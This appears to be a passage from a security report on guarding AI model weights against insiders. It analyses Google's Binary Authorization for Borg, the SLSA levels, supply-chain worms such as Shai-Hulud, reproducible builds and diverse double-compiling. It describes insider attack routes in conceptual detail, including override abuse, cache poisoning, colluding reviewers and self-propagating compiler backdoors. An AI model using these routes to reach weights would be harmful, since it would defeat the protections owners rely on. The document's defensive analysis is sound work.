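During an outage, engineers may need to run a fix before anyone can review it. They can override Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) with an emergency flag and a written justification. BAB then logs the job with a snapshot of its code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service.

For a team that serves models, the danger is that the job starts before anyone reads the alert. If an insider used the flag to run the altered release as model-server, the job would get a genuine certificate and could fetch the weights immediately. Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may exploit overrides. They want every use to raise an alarm and uses to be rare, because auditors can't pick out a malicious override among hundreds of routine ones.

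For foundational services, such as those that manage identities, Google has a stricter setting that requires a second person's approval even in an emergency, with an exception for lockouts. It also applies its highest level of protection to many other services, including Borg itself and the Cloud SQL database product. A developer could apply the stricter setting to model-server. Outages would then last longer when no second approver was awake, but that seems acceptable for a service whose weights may have been very expensive to train.

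Developers also have to decide what happens when the checking service breaks. Spradlin and colleagues say that systems often need to "fail open", letting jobs start unchecked, particularly when the check is new. In Google's description of BAB, a failure would block deployments, and engineers could bypass the block with the emergency override. Blocking is safer for weights, because otherwise anyone who could take the checking service offline could run unchecked code.

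### Services that opt out

In rare cases, Google lets a service with an adequate justification opt out of the check at deployment, but BAB still examines the service's jobs later. Services without sensitive data, and a few with approved exceptions, can turn BAB off altogether. Google claims only that the "majority" of its production workloads run verified builds of reviewed code.

An opt-out could expose the weights even if the service that opted out doesn't serve the model. Suppose model-server and a backup service can both read the weights, and the backup service has opted out because its old software doesn't fit the standard pipeline. An insider on the backup team could then run unreviewed code with access to the weights, however strict model-server's policy was.

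Google lets the owner of a data store allow access only to jobs that meet particular BAB requirements. The system that stores the weights could therefore refuse the backup service until it met the same standard as model-server, even if someone had granted it an exception. This is probably the most useful part of BAB for a developer with many internal tools to copy, because it enforces the strict rule where the weights are stored and doesn't depend on finding every service that can reach them.

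### Code from outside the company

When Google imports open-source or other third-party code, staff confirm that the change is appropriate, for instance that it is the latest version. Google says it often doesn't have the same review controls for every change outside developers make to that code.

Serving software depends heavily on outside libraries, and an update to one of them may contain thousands of changed lines. An engineer at the AI developer might approve the update after checking little more than its version number. The update would then meet BAB's requirement that a second person approve the code, even if nobody at the company had read it. An insider who could influence the outside project, or who knew that it contained malicious code, could use such an update to bring that code in without careful review.

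Google advises keeping third-party code in a repository and vetting it regularly. It also runs software from outside Google in stronger isolation, which protects other programs on the same machine. This isolation doesn't protect the weights from a library inside the serving program, because the library and the weights share memory. A developer could reduce the risk by putting the code that handles decrypted weights in a small program with few outside libraries, and reviewing those libraries line by line.

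### Machine-learning development

Google says that reviewing code before each run doesn't suit iterative development of machine-learning code. It says it uses other controls for that work but doesn't describe them.

Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that training is difficult to control because it often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records, and it may span several systems. They add that many training libraries let people load new data or code during a long run, because restarting it is expensive. A check that runs only when a job starts would miss code loaded later.

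This exception matters the most to an AI developer, since researchers may need the weights to fine-tune and evaluate models. Google runs most unreviewed workloads on a separate pool of development machines, so that unreviewed code can't exploit a kernel flaw to attack a sensitive job on the same machine. This separation doesn't protect the weights if the experiment itself has permission to read them. A developer could let unreviewed experiments query a model but require reviewed code for any job that needs its weights. Researchers who change the training code every hour would find that burdensome, and they could fairly argue that it slows down the company's main work.

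### Introducing the check elsewhere

Google had a head start because most of its teams already shared one source repository, one build system and one way of deploying software, and code review was routine. It still ran into problems with provenance statements, which its build system originally stored in a database and BAB looked up by the image's hash. Many different builds can produce the same file, so their statements shared one hash. An empty file had millions of statements, and the policy engine took far longer than its target of 100 milliseconds to find one that passed. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the provenance along with the image.

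Lees and Chuvakin report that Google first ran the check in a mode that logged violations without blocking anything. This avoided disruption, but the operations team spent more time fixing violations than preventing them. Google now usually starts blocking almost immediately on new projects. An AI developer that is still building its serving system could do the same, before dozens of services acquire exceptions that are hard to remove.

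Google has applied similar controls to at least one system for serving large models. Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs models that are too big for Google's phones. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists binary authorization among the protections, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google disabled shell access on the servers. Google designed these restrictions to keep users' data private, but they would also hinder an employee who wanted the weights. This suggests that a large developer can serve models under rules this strict, at least for some products.

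### The machine under the job

BAB controls which jobs may run but doesn't check the kernel beneath them, so an insider who installed their own kernel could read the weights without getting the altered release past BAB. Google prevents this by making job credentials depend on the host's machine credential, which Google's Titan security chip unlocks only if the intended software has booted. Borg Prime sends a job its certificate over a secure channel that the host can open only with its machine credential, so a host with the wrong kernel never receives the certificate for model-server.

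In its account of how it enforces boot integrity, last updated in May 2024, Google adds that the credential system issues a new machine credential only after confirming that the conditions on Titan's encryption key match the versions Google intends to install. Google also revokes the old credential, so an insider can't keep a host on a vulnerable kernel by blocking the update. Titan's own firmware has a further protection against rollback. Firmware can obtain keys only for its own version or earlier ones. After fixing a serious flaw in version 7, say, Google can encrypt new credentials with a version 8 key, so that version 7 can't read them even if it still starts.

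Google also verifies the signature on the baseboard management controller's firmware, and on some machines it checks firmware in attached devices such as network cards. Many of its newer machines have several security chips, each responsible for part of the hardware. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains that the job scheduler sends these chips a fresh random number before giving a machine work. Each chip returns signed measurements that include the number, so nobody can replay an old response. The scheduler then compares the measurements with a signed policy for that machine.

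On hosts that serve models, the accelerators also need to be inside this boundary. Google says it extended its hardware security design to its own AI chips, TPUs, starting with the sixth generation, and that Private AI Compute runs only attested workloads on its trusted machines. Developers who buy accelerators from another company depend on what that company's chips can measure.

None of this stops an insider who can change which versions Google intends to install. Google acknowledges that attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software, and its boot documents don't specify how many people must approve a new intended version. A developer copying the design should require a second person to review every edit to the list of intended versions, as BAB does for a service's policy. Someone who can physically tap the connection between Titan and the main processor might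 also obtain the decrypted machine credential. Google is developing an open standard to prevent this.

### The altered release and the four insiders

The lone engineer can't run the altered release by building it on a laptop, building it from an unapproved change or using an unapproved setting. Most engineers can't use the emergency override either, because only the staff who operate a service may deploy jobs under its identity. An insider among those staff could use the override alone unless the developer requires a second approval. If the override is unavailable and old releases are blocked, the lone engineer has to get a reviewer to approve the malicious change.

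**The key custodian** gains little from signing an image, because BAB also requires provenance from the official build system. Two other keys would be far more useful. With the key that signs provenance statements, the custodian could make the altered release look properly built. With the key that Borg Prime uses to issue certificates, the custodian could give the release the identity of model-server without any check by BAB. At four billion containers a week, or about 6,600 every second, it isn't practical for several people to approve each use of these keys, so software has to use them automatically. The developer can still require several people to approve any change to that software.

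A pipeline administrator could order the build system to sign a false statement or change BAB so that it accepts everything. Google tries to prevent this by applying its strictest rules to the systems that enforce the rules. Its most security-critical services run only reviewed code, and it keeps Borg's controlling software on dedicated machines. If these measures work, an administrator has no more power than a lone engineer. But Google says little about how it protects BAB itself, mentioning only strict automated requirements and additional manual controls. Spradlin and colleagues call locking out administrators the most challenging step and leave the details out of their chapter. Locking them out would be even harder at a small company, where the same three people may run the repository, the build system and the hosts.

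**The colluding pair** can get the altered release past BAB the same way they get it signed: one writes the change and the other approves it. They could also approve a weaker policy for model-server or each other's emergency access. Spradlin and colleagues list collusion and an outsider taking over two accounts as limits of code review. Google's rule that a system's owners must approve changes to it limits who can collude, since two engineers from unrelated teams couldn't change the serving software on their own. A developer could limit this further by also requiring a separate security team to approve any code that handles decrypted weights.

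## What the SLSA levels guarantee against an insider

SLSA sets out requirements much like those of Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, in a form that any company can apply to its own tools. It cites Google's system as its case study of a company applying the specification internally to reduce insider risk.

Under SLSA's principle "trust platforms, verify artifacts", each platform that a company trusts needs extensive manual study and gives attackers another target. SLSA therefore advises having as few as possible, for instance one build platform that every team shares. An insider acting alone then has to attack one well-defended platform instead of the weakest of many. But whoever runs the shared platform can affect every image in the company.

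### Two tracks and seven levels

SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, grades software on two scales called tracks. The Build track covers how source code became an image, and the Source track covers how changes got into the source code. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it on the same track.

| Level | Main requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | The build platform automatically produces a provenance statement, which may be unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
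| Build L2 | A hosted build platform produces and signs the statement itself | Exposes tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform stops builds from influencing each other and keeps its signing secrets away from build steps | Prevents tampering during the build |
| Source L1 | The source is in a version control system | Gives each version a unique identifier |
| Source L2 | The system preserves the full history and records who made each change | Ties changes to people |
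| Source L3 | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches | Gives evidence that the rules were in force |
| Source L4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | Prevents one person from changing the source alone |

SLSA's *Build* describes provenance statements at Build L1 as trivial to forge. At Build L2, forgery takes a deliberate attack, though it may still be easy. The specification presents this as a deterrent to people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, but an employee who has decided to steal model weights has presumably accepted that risk already. At Build L3, forging a statement requires exploiting a flaw in the build platform, which the specification describes as beyond most adversaries.

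For Source L4, SLSA's *Source* requires both parties to be humans authorised by the organisation to propose and approve changes. One of them may be the author. They have to approve the final version, so an engineer can't get a change approved and then edit it. Approval in one repository or branch doesn't carry over to another. The source system must show reviewers a readable comparison of the old and new text, but for files that aren't text, a readable display is only recommended.

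A claim of "SLSA Level 3" doesn't mean much unless it specifies the track. Build L3 has no requirement about who wrote or reviewed the source. Source L3 requires the organisation to enforce the rules it has chosen, but the only rule might be that every change passes its tests. A company could reach Level 3 on both tracks and still let any engineer change the serving software without a second person's approval.

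"Level 4" can mean three different things in SLSA. Before version 1.0 came out in April 2023, SLSA had a single scale from 1 to 4 that covered both source and build. Version 1.0 dropped the source requirements, and version 1.2 brought them back as a separate track with four levels. Source L4 therefore guarantees nothing about the build, unlike the old Level 4. A working draft also describes a future Build L4, which concerns records of dependencies.

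A source system issues a signed summary stating the level of each version of the code, but SLSA's list of permitted values for that summary runs only from 0 to 3, leaving out level 4, which requires two-party review. This is probably an oversight, but a developer that wants its deployment check to require two-party review should make sure its tools can express that, perhaps with a custom label, which the format allows.

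### One provenance statement, field by field

Here is what a provenance statement might contain for an imaginary release of an AI developer's serving software, using the fields that SLSA defines:

| Field | Example value | What the verifier should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Hash of the serving image | Compare with the hash of the image it received |
| `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Confirm the format |
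| `buildType` | The developer's standard container build | Compare with the expected type |
| `externalParameters` | Repository "serving", branch "release" | Compare every value, and reject unknown entries |
| `internalParameters` | Size of the build machine | Nothing, because the trusted platform sets it |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Hash of the source version, plus libraries and their hashes | Check as far as the developer wants |
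| `builder.id` | The developer's central build platform | Confirm that it trusts this platform and that the right key signed |
| `metadata` | Build number, start and finish times | Nothing, but investigators may need it |
| `byproducts` | Build logs | Nothing, but investigators may need them |

The verifier is the program that decides whether to accept an image. It keeps a list of build platforms, with each platform's signing key and the highest level the verifier trusts it to reach. A platform that claims Build L3 may be listed as only L2.

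If an insider has the official platform build the altered release from their own copy of the repository, the platform signs an accurate statement and the hash matches. The verifier still rejects the image, because `externalParameters` contains the address of the insider's copy. If the insider uses the right repository but switches on an extra debugging option, the option appears as an entry the verifier doesn't recognise, and SLSA recommends rejecting those too. It also recommends keeping such options in the source repository. Changing them then requires the same approval as changing code, and the verifier has fewer values to compare.

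The statement identifies an exact version of the source but doesn't record whether anyone reviewed it. To enforce Source L4, the verifier has to use that version's hash to look up the source system's summary for it. In an October 2025 walkthrough on SLSA's blog, the pipeline makes this check before the build starts and refuses any version without a record of Source L3 or higher. A developer worried about insiders would have to raise the minimum to Source L4, which requires two-party review.

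### Why someone has to refuse

Perfect Build L3 provenance for a serving image makes no difference if hosts will also run an altered release that has none. SLSA's *Build* warns that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". It suggests inspecting provenance when developers upload a package, when a customer installs it, or in a separate monitoring service. Monitoring is the weakest of these because, as SLSA notes, finding a bad package does little good unless someone acts on it.

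An AI developer has two good places to refuse an image. One is the point where the scheduler starts a job, as Google does with Binary Authorization for Borg. The other is the service that releases the key for decrypting the weights. Refusing the image there protects the weights even if someone manages to start the job.

The guidance on verification, though, assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but can't write to the source repository and has no insider access to any trusted system. That describes an outsider with a stolen upload password fairly well, but not an engineer who can change the source on their own. Correct provenance won't reveal what that engineer did. Source L4 takes away that ability, but an insider can still tamper with the build if the build platform is weak, so a developer needs Build L3 as well.

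The next table assumes that the developer refuses every image below the stated level. It treats each track separately.

| Level | Lone engineer | Colluding pair | Pipeline administrator | Key custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Can forge provenance | Can forge provenance | Can forge provenance | Can forge provenance |
| Build L2 | Can't swap the finished image, but may tamper during the build | Same as one engineer | Can make the platform sign a false statement | Can't use an outside image without the provenance key |
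| Build L3 | Has to change the source | Has to change the source | Can still make the platform sign a false statement | Still needs the provenance key |
| Source L1 | Can change the source alone | Can change the source | Can change the source | Little effect |
| Source L2 | Can change the source alone, under their own name | Can change it, under their own names | Can act alone unless the system restrains administrators | Little effect |
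| Source L3 | Can change it alone if the organisation's rules allow | Can change it within those rules | Same as Source L2 | Little effect |
| Source L4 | Needs a second person | Can approve each other's changes | Same as Source L2 | Little effect |

Higher levels of the Build track add almost no protection against an administrator of the build platform, because Build L3 is designed to protect the platform from its users. SLSA states that Build L3 doesn't cover a malicious insider at the build platform, and it leaves each verifier to decide which platforms to trust.

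The Source track helps somewhat more against administrators who run only a repository. If one of them briefly turns off the review rule, the source system must treat the rule as lapsed and restart its period of continuous use from a later version. A verifier that requires an unbroken record could then refuse the release. This works only if the administrator can't also edit the record.

Someone who runs the whole source platform has more options. SLSA gives the example of an employee at a code-hosting company who serves one version of the source to a customer's build system and the normal version to everyone else. Reviewers would have approved the normal version, which the build never used. SLSA advises customers not to accept a platform's claims unless they trust its controls on its own administrators. It suggests audit logs and two-person approval for infrastructure changes.

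### What the specification leaves out

The working draft of SLSA's threat list marks three ways of defeating code review as "not currently addressed": two trusted people collude, a reviewer misunderstands a harmful change, or a reviewer approves a change without reading it. For collusion, the draft suggests requiring more reviewers or more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns. It offers no remedy for the other two.

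Source L4 requires two people to agree to a change, but it only recommends that reviews cover security. The specification uses the word "should", which marks a recommendation in this kind of document. A company can therefore meet Source L4 even if its reviewers spend ten seconds on each change.

It's hard to see how SLSA could do much better here, because software can confirm that two authorised accounts approved the final version but can't confirm that either person understood it. The specification's rules on readable comparisons and final versions do remove obstacles to a good review. Finding out how often attentive reviewers catch a deliberately harmful change would take experiments.

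Some other exclusions affect model weights too:

- SLSA doesn't address flaws in the source control software itself, so an insider who can exploit one may get around the review rule.
- It doesn't address someone deleting the source after a build. The image would still have valid provenance, but investigators couldn't read the code behind it.
- An image's level is independent of its dependencies' levels. Serving software at Build L3 may include libraries that have no provenance at all.

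### The exception for trusted robots

Source L4 has one built-in exception, under which an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy so that it can, for example, merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation that the organisation has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and codebase no single person can influence. Its examples are Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to outside libraries, and bots that move code between repositories.

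SLSA's draft threat list recommends removing exceptions for automated changes and requiring two people to review a robot's changes, without counting the robot as one of them. There is a practical reason for such exceptions, since a large migration can produce thousands of mechanical edits, and reviewers who have to approve them all will probably stop reading.

For a host that can read model weights, the stricter advice seems right. If an exempt bot updated the serving software's libraries, code from outside the company could reach the weights without anyone there approving even the version number. The exemption also gives insiders a route, because an engineer who controls both their own account and a bot with approval rights can act as author and reviewer. Under SLSA, organisations should track who controls both.

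AI coding agents fit the definition badly. Its safeguard covers the robot's identity and codebase, but an agent's output also depends heavily on its instructions. A company could control an agent's software perfectly and still let one engineer tell it what to write. Read literally, the exemption might apply to that agent, and the engineer could then change the source without anyone else's approval. A developer that uses such agents would do better to treat each one as an untrusted author and require two humans to approve its work.

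### The Shai-Hulud worms

Shai-Hulud is a family of malicious programs that spread through public package registries, where programmers download libraries. *TanStack and the provenance gap* dates the first wave to 15 September 2025. When a victim installs an infected package, the program searches the machine for credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages. According to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem*, it looks for publishing tokens, cloud credentials and server login keys. An attacker who collects these from an AI developer's engineers can do what a lone engineer can, and more if one of the victims runs the pipeline.

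According to Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2*, the worm's earlier waves stole tokens for npm, the main JavaScript registry, and uploaded packages under the victims' names. A stolen upload token doesn't make the project's build platform sign a provenance statement, so a customer that required official provenance would have refused the infected version. But the customer could require it only for projects that already published provenance.

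The May 2026 wave of attacks got past that check. Its best-known victim was TanStack, a collection of popular JavaScript libraries. TanStack had two-factor login on all its maintainers' accounts, published through an automated workflow that didn't rely on long-lived passwords, and provided signed provenance for every release. VentureBeat reports that on 11 May the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. Within 48 hours the campaign had grown to 403 malicious versions of 172 packages, some of them on PyPI, the package registry for Python, in which much machine-learning software is written.

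SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) traces the failure to the release workflow, which loaded files from a cache of earlier build results where the attackers had planted code. The code ran inside the official workflow and read a short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory. The token let the attackers publish directly to npm and obtain validly signed provenance. Each provenance statement listed the correct repository, workflow and branch. SLSA states plainly that valid provenance did not protect users.

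A verifier comparing fields would have found nothing wrong. Source L4 wouldn't have helped either, since the harmful code came from the cache, not the reviewed branch. The two requirements that mattered are at Build L3: builds must not influence one another, and build steps must not be able to access signing secrets.

VentureBeat and Vectra AI both describe the malicious packages' provenance as Build Level 3. That looks wrong, or at least too generous. A 2023 post on SLSA's blog describes npm's provenance as Build Level 2, and SLSA lists cache poisoning among the attacks that Build Level 3 has to prevent. This workflow lacked the isolation that Build Level 3 requires, whatever level customers assigned to the build service. A verifier that looks up a platform's level in a list cannot detect that a particular workflow lacks this isolation.

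The same weakness would be serious inside an AI developer. If experimental builds and releases of the serving software share a cache, a lone engineer could get harmful code into a release without showing it to any reviewer. Under SLSA's remedy, the cache should identify each entry by everything that went into it, including the compiler and its settings. In addition, either only the trusted part of the platform may write to the cache, or every entry must have its own Build L3 provenance. Publishing, like signing, should also happen in a separate process that never runs code from the build or its libraries.

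### Draft protections for the build machine

Two further SLSA tracks, Build Environment and Dependency, would cover some of these gaps. SLSA's *Current activities* still lists both as drafts and says the Build Environment track may change significantly.

The draft in SLSA's *Build Environment track* concerns the machine on which a build runs. It has three levels:

- **Build Environment L1 (draft)** requires signed provenance for the build image, which is the template for the build machine's operating system and tools.
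- **Build Environment L2 (draft)** requires a signed report of what the build machine loaded as it started. The platform compares those measurements with approved values before it assigns a build to the machine.
- **Build Environment L3 (draft)** extends the checks to the physical host and relies on its hardware. In practice the build runs in a confidential virtual machine.

Build Environment L2 is meant to stop someone with a build platform administrator's credentials from logging in to a build machine and altering a build in progress. To block this, the producer of the build image must remove the cloud provider's remote-access tools from it. Build Environment L3 is meant to protect against an attacker with administrator credentials at the cloud provider, or malicious software on the provider's hosts. It doesn't cover physical tampering or side channels, which leak information indirectly,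 for example through timing.

It is unclear how far the draft restrains a developer's own pipeline administrator, because the draft contradicts itself. Its overview lists tampering through the platform's control plane, which assigns builds and checks their machines, as the focus of L2. A later note treats the control plane as trusted at both L2 and L3 because it does this checking. An administrator who controls it could approve a machine that should have failed, or send altered instructions to a good machine.

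The draft does mention a solution, which is to let a third party verify the machine's report. An AI developer could have the service that signs images do this, provided that different people run it. The developer would also need to ensure that the control plane has no back door into the build machine, and to check the build instructions separately.

### Draft protections for dependencies

In SLSA version 1.2, a provenance statement's list of dependencies is only "best effort", even at Build L3, so a build script might download a helper library that never appears in the list. The draft Build L4 would require the platform to make the list complete, for example by fetching everything itself before the build or by intercepting network traffic. The main stated benefit is that a verifier could then check each dependency's own provenance in turn. Developers investigating a compromised library would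 also know which serving images contained it.

Build L4 would not make those dependencies safe. The draft *Dependency* track deals with how a company brings them in:

| Draft level | What the company's ingestion system has to do |
|---|---|
| Dependency L1 | Record each outside package it brings in |
| Dependency L2 | Serve as the configured route for all packages, verify their hashes and any publisher signatures, and sign its records |
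| Dependency L3 | Block other routes, check the publisher's own provenance where it exists, and isolate packages from each other and from its signing key |

SLSA's *Dependency Track* cites Shai-Hulud as the reason for the isolation rules. Many packages run code during installation, and a malicious one could steal the key the company uses to sign its records and forge records about itself. At Dependency L3, no process that has run a package's code can access that key.

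The draft's detailed requirements for this level, "Screened", are weaker than the name suggests. A summary table lists a malware feed, a deny-list and a minimum age for new versions, but the detailed requirements leave all three to the company, as does SLSA's account of its current activities. Of the three, a minimum age might have mattered most. *TanStack and the provenance gap* reports that a command-line tool from the password manager Bitwarden was malicious for only 93 minutes in April 2026, so a company that waited a few days before accepting new versions would have avoided it. But waiting does little against a patient insider who plants code in an outside library that nobody else examines.

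### How many projects use it

Google announced support for SLSA Level 3 provenance in its commercial build service in 2022, and npm began accepting provenance statements in 2023. But most open-source projects don't yet publish build and source records, according to SLSA, which gives no percentage. An AI developer that refused every library without these records would have very few left to use, which is partly why SLSA has a Dependency track.

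Companies can go further with their own code. In a December 2025 post on SLSA's blog, Brett Smith, a developer at the analytics company SAS Institute, describes aiming for Build L3 in most releases and making two-party review the standard for production code. SAS had a commercial reason to do this, because a 2021 executive order had set security requirements for selling software to the US government. His account suggests that a large software company finds these levels worth pursuing, but he gives no data on attacks stopped.

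SLSA suggests that customers should require certification by an outside auditor for the software they buy. A developer that applies the levels to its own serving software has no customer to require certification, so it would have to commission the audit itself.

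## Checking the builder by rebuilding the software elsewhere

Even at SLSA's Build L3, whoever runs the build platform can build something other than the reviewed source and sign a false statement about it. A developer can check for this by having other people build the same source on other machines and comparing the results.

The Reproducible Builds project, a group of free-software developers, has promoted this check for over a decade. Reproducible Builds (2026) argues that anyone can read the source code of free software, but almost everyone installs a version that someone else compiled. If the same source always gave an identical result, several third parties could build it and agree on whether anyone had tampered with the compiled version. Levsen (2026) describes a public service in *reproduce.debian.net* that does this for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. He asks others to run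 the same service so that users don't have to trust only him.

The project defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. A rebuilder only has to compare two hashes to check a copy.

### Why honest builds differ

Two honest people who compile the same source often get different files. The differences are usually harmless, but they change the hash just as a backdoor would. Developers therefore have to remove the harmless differences before a mismatch is good evidence of tampering.

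| Cause | What gets into the image | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The date and time of the build | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
| File order | Files in whatever order the disk listed them | Sort the list first |
| Paths | The folder where the build ran | Build in the same folder everywhere, or leave the path out |
| Parallelism | Results in the order that parallel tasks finished, or the number of processor cores | Sort the results and leave out the number of cores |
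| Machine details | Kernel version, time zone or language | Use a standard environment |
| Random values | A new identifier for each build | Calculate the identifier from the source |
| Embedded signatures | A signature that only the key holder can make | Compare first and sign afterwards, in a separate file |

In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) searched 86,317 mismatched packages for causes that software could recognise. They found build dates in 14.8% of them, environment variables in 2.2%, random build identifiers in 2.2% and machine details in 1.3%. Together, these causes explained only 19.7% of the mismatches. Engineers would have to investigate many of the others individually, usually with diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files and shows where they differ.

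Embedded signatures are a particular problem when rebuilding the Linux kernel. Linux loads many drivers as separate files called modules, and it can refuse any module without a valid signature. Weißschuh (2026), in *[PATCH v4 00/17] module* explains that no two builds match if each generates a new signing key, but if the distributor keeps one secret key, nobody else can produce the signatures. He proposes replacing the signatures with hashes of the approved modules, stored inside the kernel.

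Siewior (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/9] module*, quotes an objection from James Bottomley, another kernel developer. Bottomley says rebuilders can reproduce the core of the kernel exactly by reading the public key out of the finished kernel and supplying it as an input. That seems right, but rebuilders would still have to strip the signatures from the modules before comparing them, and Weißschuh considers such exclusions error-prone. The openSUSE distribution already signs its modules outside the build. Wiedemann (2025), in *Looking for feedback on CONFIG_MODULE_HASHES for Linux*, would like to stop doing this because there are 5,289 modules to sign. Weißschuh posted a fifth version of his proposal in May 2026.

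### Requiring several rebuilders to agree

Suppose an AI developer appoints *n* rebuilders, each with its own administrators, and lets a host accept an image only if at least *k* of them obtained the same hash. A release would go through these steps:

1. The official platform builds the image and records the hash of the source version, the tools and the build instructions.
2. Each rebuilder fetches that source version directly from the repository, confirms its hash and builds it on its own machines.
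3. Each rebuilder signs a statement giving the source hash and the image hash it obtained.
4. The host hashes the image it received and counts the valid statements, from different rebuilders, that contain this image hash and an approved source hash. If there are fewer than *k*, it refuses to run the image.

The service that releases the key for decrypting the weights could do the last step instead. The rebuilders need the source code of the serving software but not the weights.

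If an insider controls *f* of the rebuilders, the altered release can collect at most *f* statements, so *k* must be greater than *f*. The insider could also make those rebuilders refuse to sign honest releases. The remaining *n* − *f* must then be enough, so *n* − *f* must be at least *k*. Together these conditions require

*n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

Three rebuilders with *k* = 2 can therefore tolerate one corrupt member, and five with *k* = 3 can tolerate two.

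*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) announced a tool for Debian users that already applies such a rule. The tool installs a package only if a chosen number of the user's trusted rebuilders have confirmed it. Its documentation calls it very experimental and warns that users have to trust the rebuilders not to collude in large enough numbers to defeat the rule.

The tool also lets users exempt packages from the check, because nobody can yet assemble a practical Debian system from reproducible packages alone. kpcyrd gives the Linux kernel as an example of a package that needs an exemption. A developer that copied this exemption onto an ordinary host would skip the check on a program that can read the weights.

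Malka and colleagues found that most of the infrastructure for checking agreement between builders didn't exist yet. It has grown a little since then. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding services for Debian, and Reproducible Builds notes in its April 2026 report that openSUSE has added rebuild verification to its build service.

### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds attack is the best-known case in which rebuilding would have helped. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that many US government agencies used to manage their networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes malicious software that intruders installed on SolarWinds' build server. When the server compiled Orion, this software replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds then signed the compiled program and sent it to customers as an ordinary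 update.

Most of the obvious checks would have found nothing. The source repository was clean, the signature was valid, and the server held the correct source file again by the end of the build. A second build on the same server would probably have matched the first, because the malicious software would have altered both.

A build from the repository on an unaffected machine would have given a different hash from the shipped build. Krebs on Security reports that the intruders tested their method first, and SolarWinds shipped an update containing their test code in October 2019. The backdoor went into the product by February 2020, so comparing hashes in October could have exposed the intruders about four months before they added the backdoor.

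That comparison depends on several assumptions:

- Orion's builds were reproducible. If they had normally differed by a few timestamps, staff would probably have dismissed one more mismatch.
- The second machine took its source from the repository. A copy from the build server, taken during the build, could have included the replaced file.
- The intruders hadn't also taken over the second machine.
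- Someone held the release back until the hashes matched.

An AI developer can meet the last of these by having the host count the rebuilders' statements, so nobody has to notice an alarm.

### When every rebuilder uses the same compiler

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that would get past all of these rebuilders. People usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older version of the same compiler. Suppose someone has altered a compiler's executable so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a login program. Suppose also that when it compiles its own source code, it adds both behaviours to the new compiler. The source code of the compiler and the login program can then be clean, but every login program the compiler produces has the backdoor.

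*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, ACSAC 2005) traces the altered-compiler attack to a 1974 publication by Karger and Schell. Thompson demonstrated it by gaining complete control of another system, whose owners never found out. If the altered compiler targeted a model-serving program instead of a login program, five rebuilders who had all downloaded that compiler would obtain the same altered image and report a match.

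Wheeler's remedy is diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to check the first. Here *A* is the suspect compiler's executable, *s* is its source code, and *A*(*s*) is the result of compiling *s* with *A*. The second compiler, *T*, should have an unrelated origin.

1. Compile *s* with *A* and confirm that the result is identical to *A*. If it isn't, the build isn't reproducible or *s* is the wrong source. An altered compiler that copies itself passes this step.
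2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *X* = *T*(*s*). Its bytes will differ from those of *A*, because *T* translates code in its own way, but *X* should behave exactly as *s* prescribes.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *X*, to get *Y* = *X*(*s*).
4. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit for bit.

If *A* has no backdoor, *A* and *X* are two versions of the same program and must give the same output for the same input. So *Y* = *X*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) = *A*. If *A* contains a backdoor that copies itself, *T* still made *X* from clean source, so *X* won't contain the backdoor and *Y* will differ from *A*.

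Wheeler concludes in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, that a match between the rebuilt and original executables shows the original corresponds to its source, provided certain assumptions hold. The second compiler, *T*, may have other faults, but it must compile the source, *s*, faithfully. The same person must not have altered both compilers in matching ways. Someone still has to read *s*, because a backdoor written openly in the compiler's source would pass the check.

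Another approach, bootstrapping from a small seed, avoids inheriting a compiler. The seed is a program of a few hundred bytes, small enough for a person to check every instruction by hand. It builds a simple assembler from readable source, the assembler builds a very basic compiler, and each tool builds a more capable one until the chain reaches a modern compiler. That compiler could also serve as *T* in Wheeler's test. The seed still has to run on a processor and firmware that someone else made.

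Neither method works well for code that runs on GPUs. Developers generally compile that code with the chip maker's tools. Where those tools are closed, rebuilders don't have the compiler's source code to compile, so they would all have to use the same executable from the chip maker.

### How much software reproduces

Debian has some of the highest rates of reproducible builds for a large collection of software. Levsen's service tries to reproduce the exact file of each official package using its recorded build environment. An older test by Reproducible Builds is harder to pass because it varies the conditions between builds. Malka and colleagues compared their own builds of Nixpkgs, a collection of packages for the Nix package manager, with the official files from 2017 to 2023.

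Reproducible Builds also summarises two recent papers. Nanni and colleagues rebuilt Android apps from the F-Droid store, all of which had been reproducible when F-Droid first published them. Dietrich and colleagues studied releases on the Python registry PyPI.

| Software | What the test covered | Bit-for-bit identical |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next version, May 2026 | Official packages for 64-bit PC processors, of which 512 source packages failed | 97.2% |
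| The same version, varied conditions | 38,239 packages | 95.4% |
| Nixpkgs, 2017–2023 | 709,816 builds from 17 snapshots | 69–91% per snapshot, apart from a dip in 2020 |
| F-Droid | 18,904 app versions | 94% of the 83% that still built, or about 78% overall |
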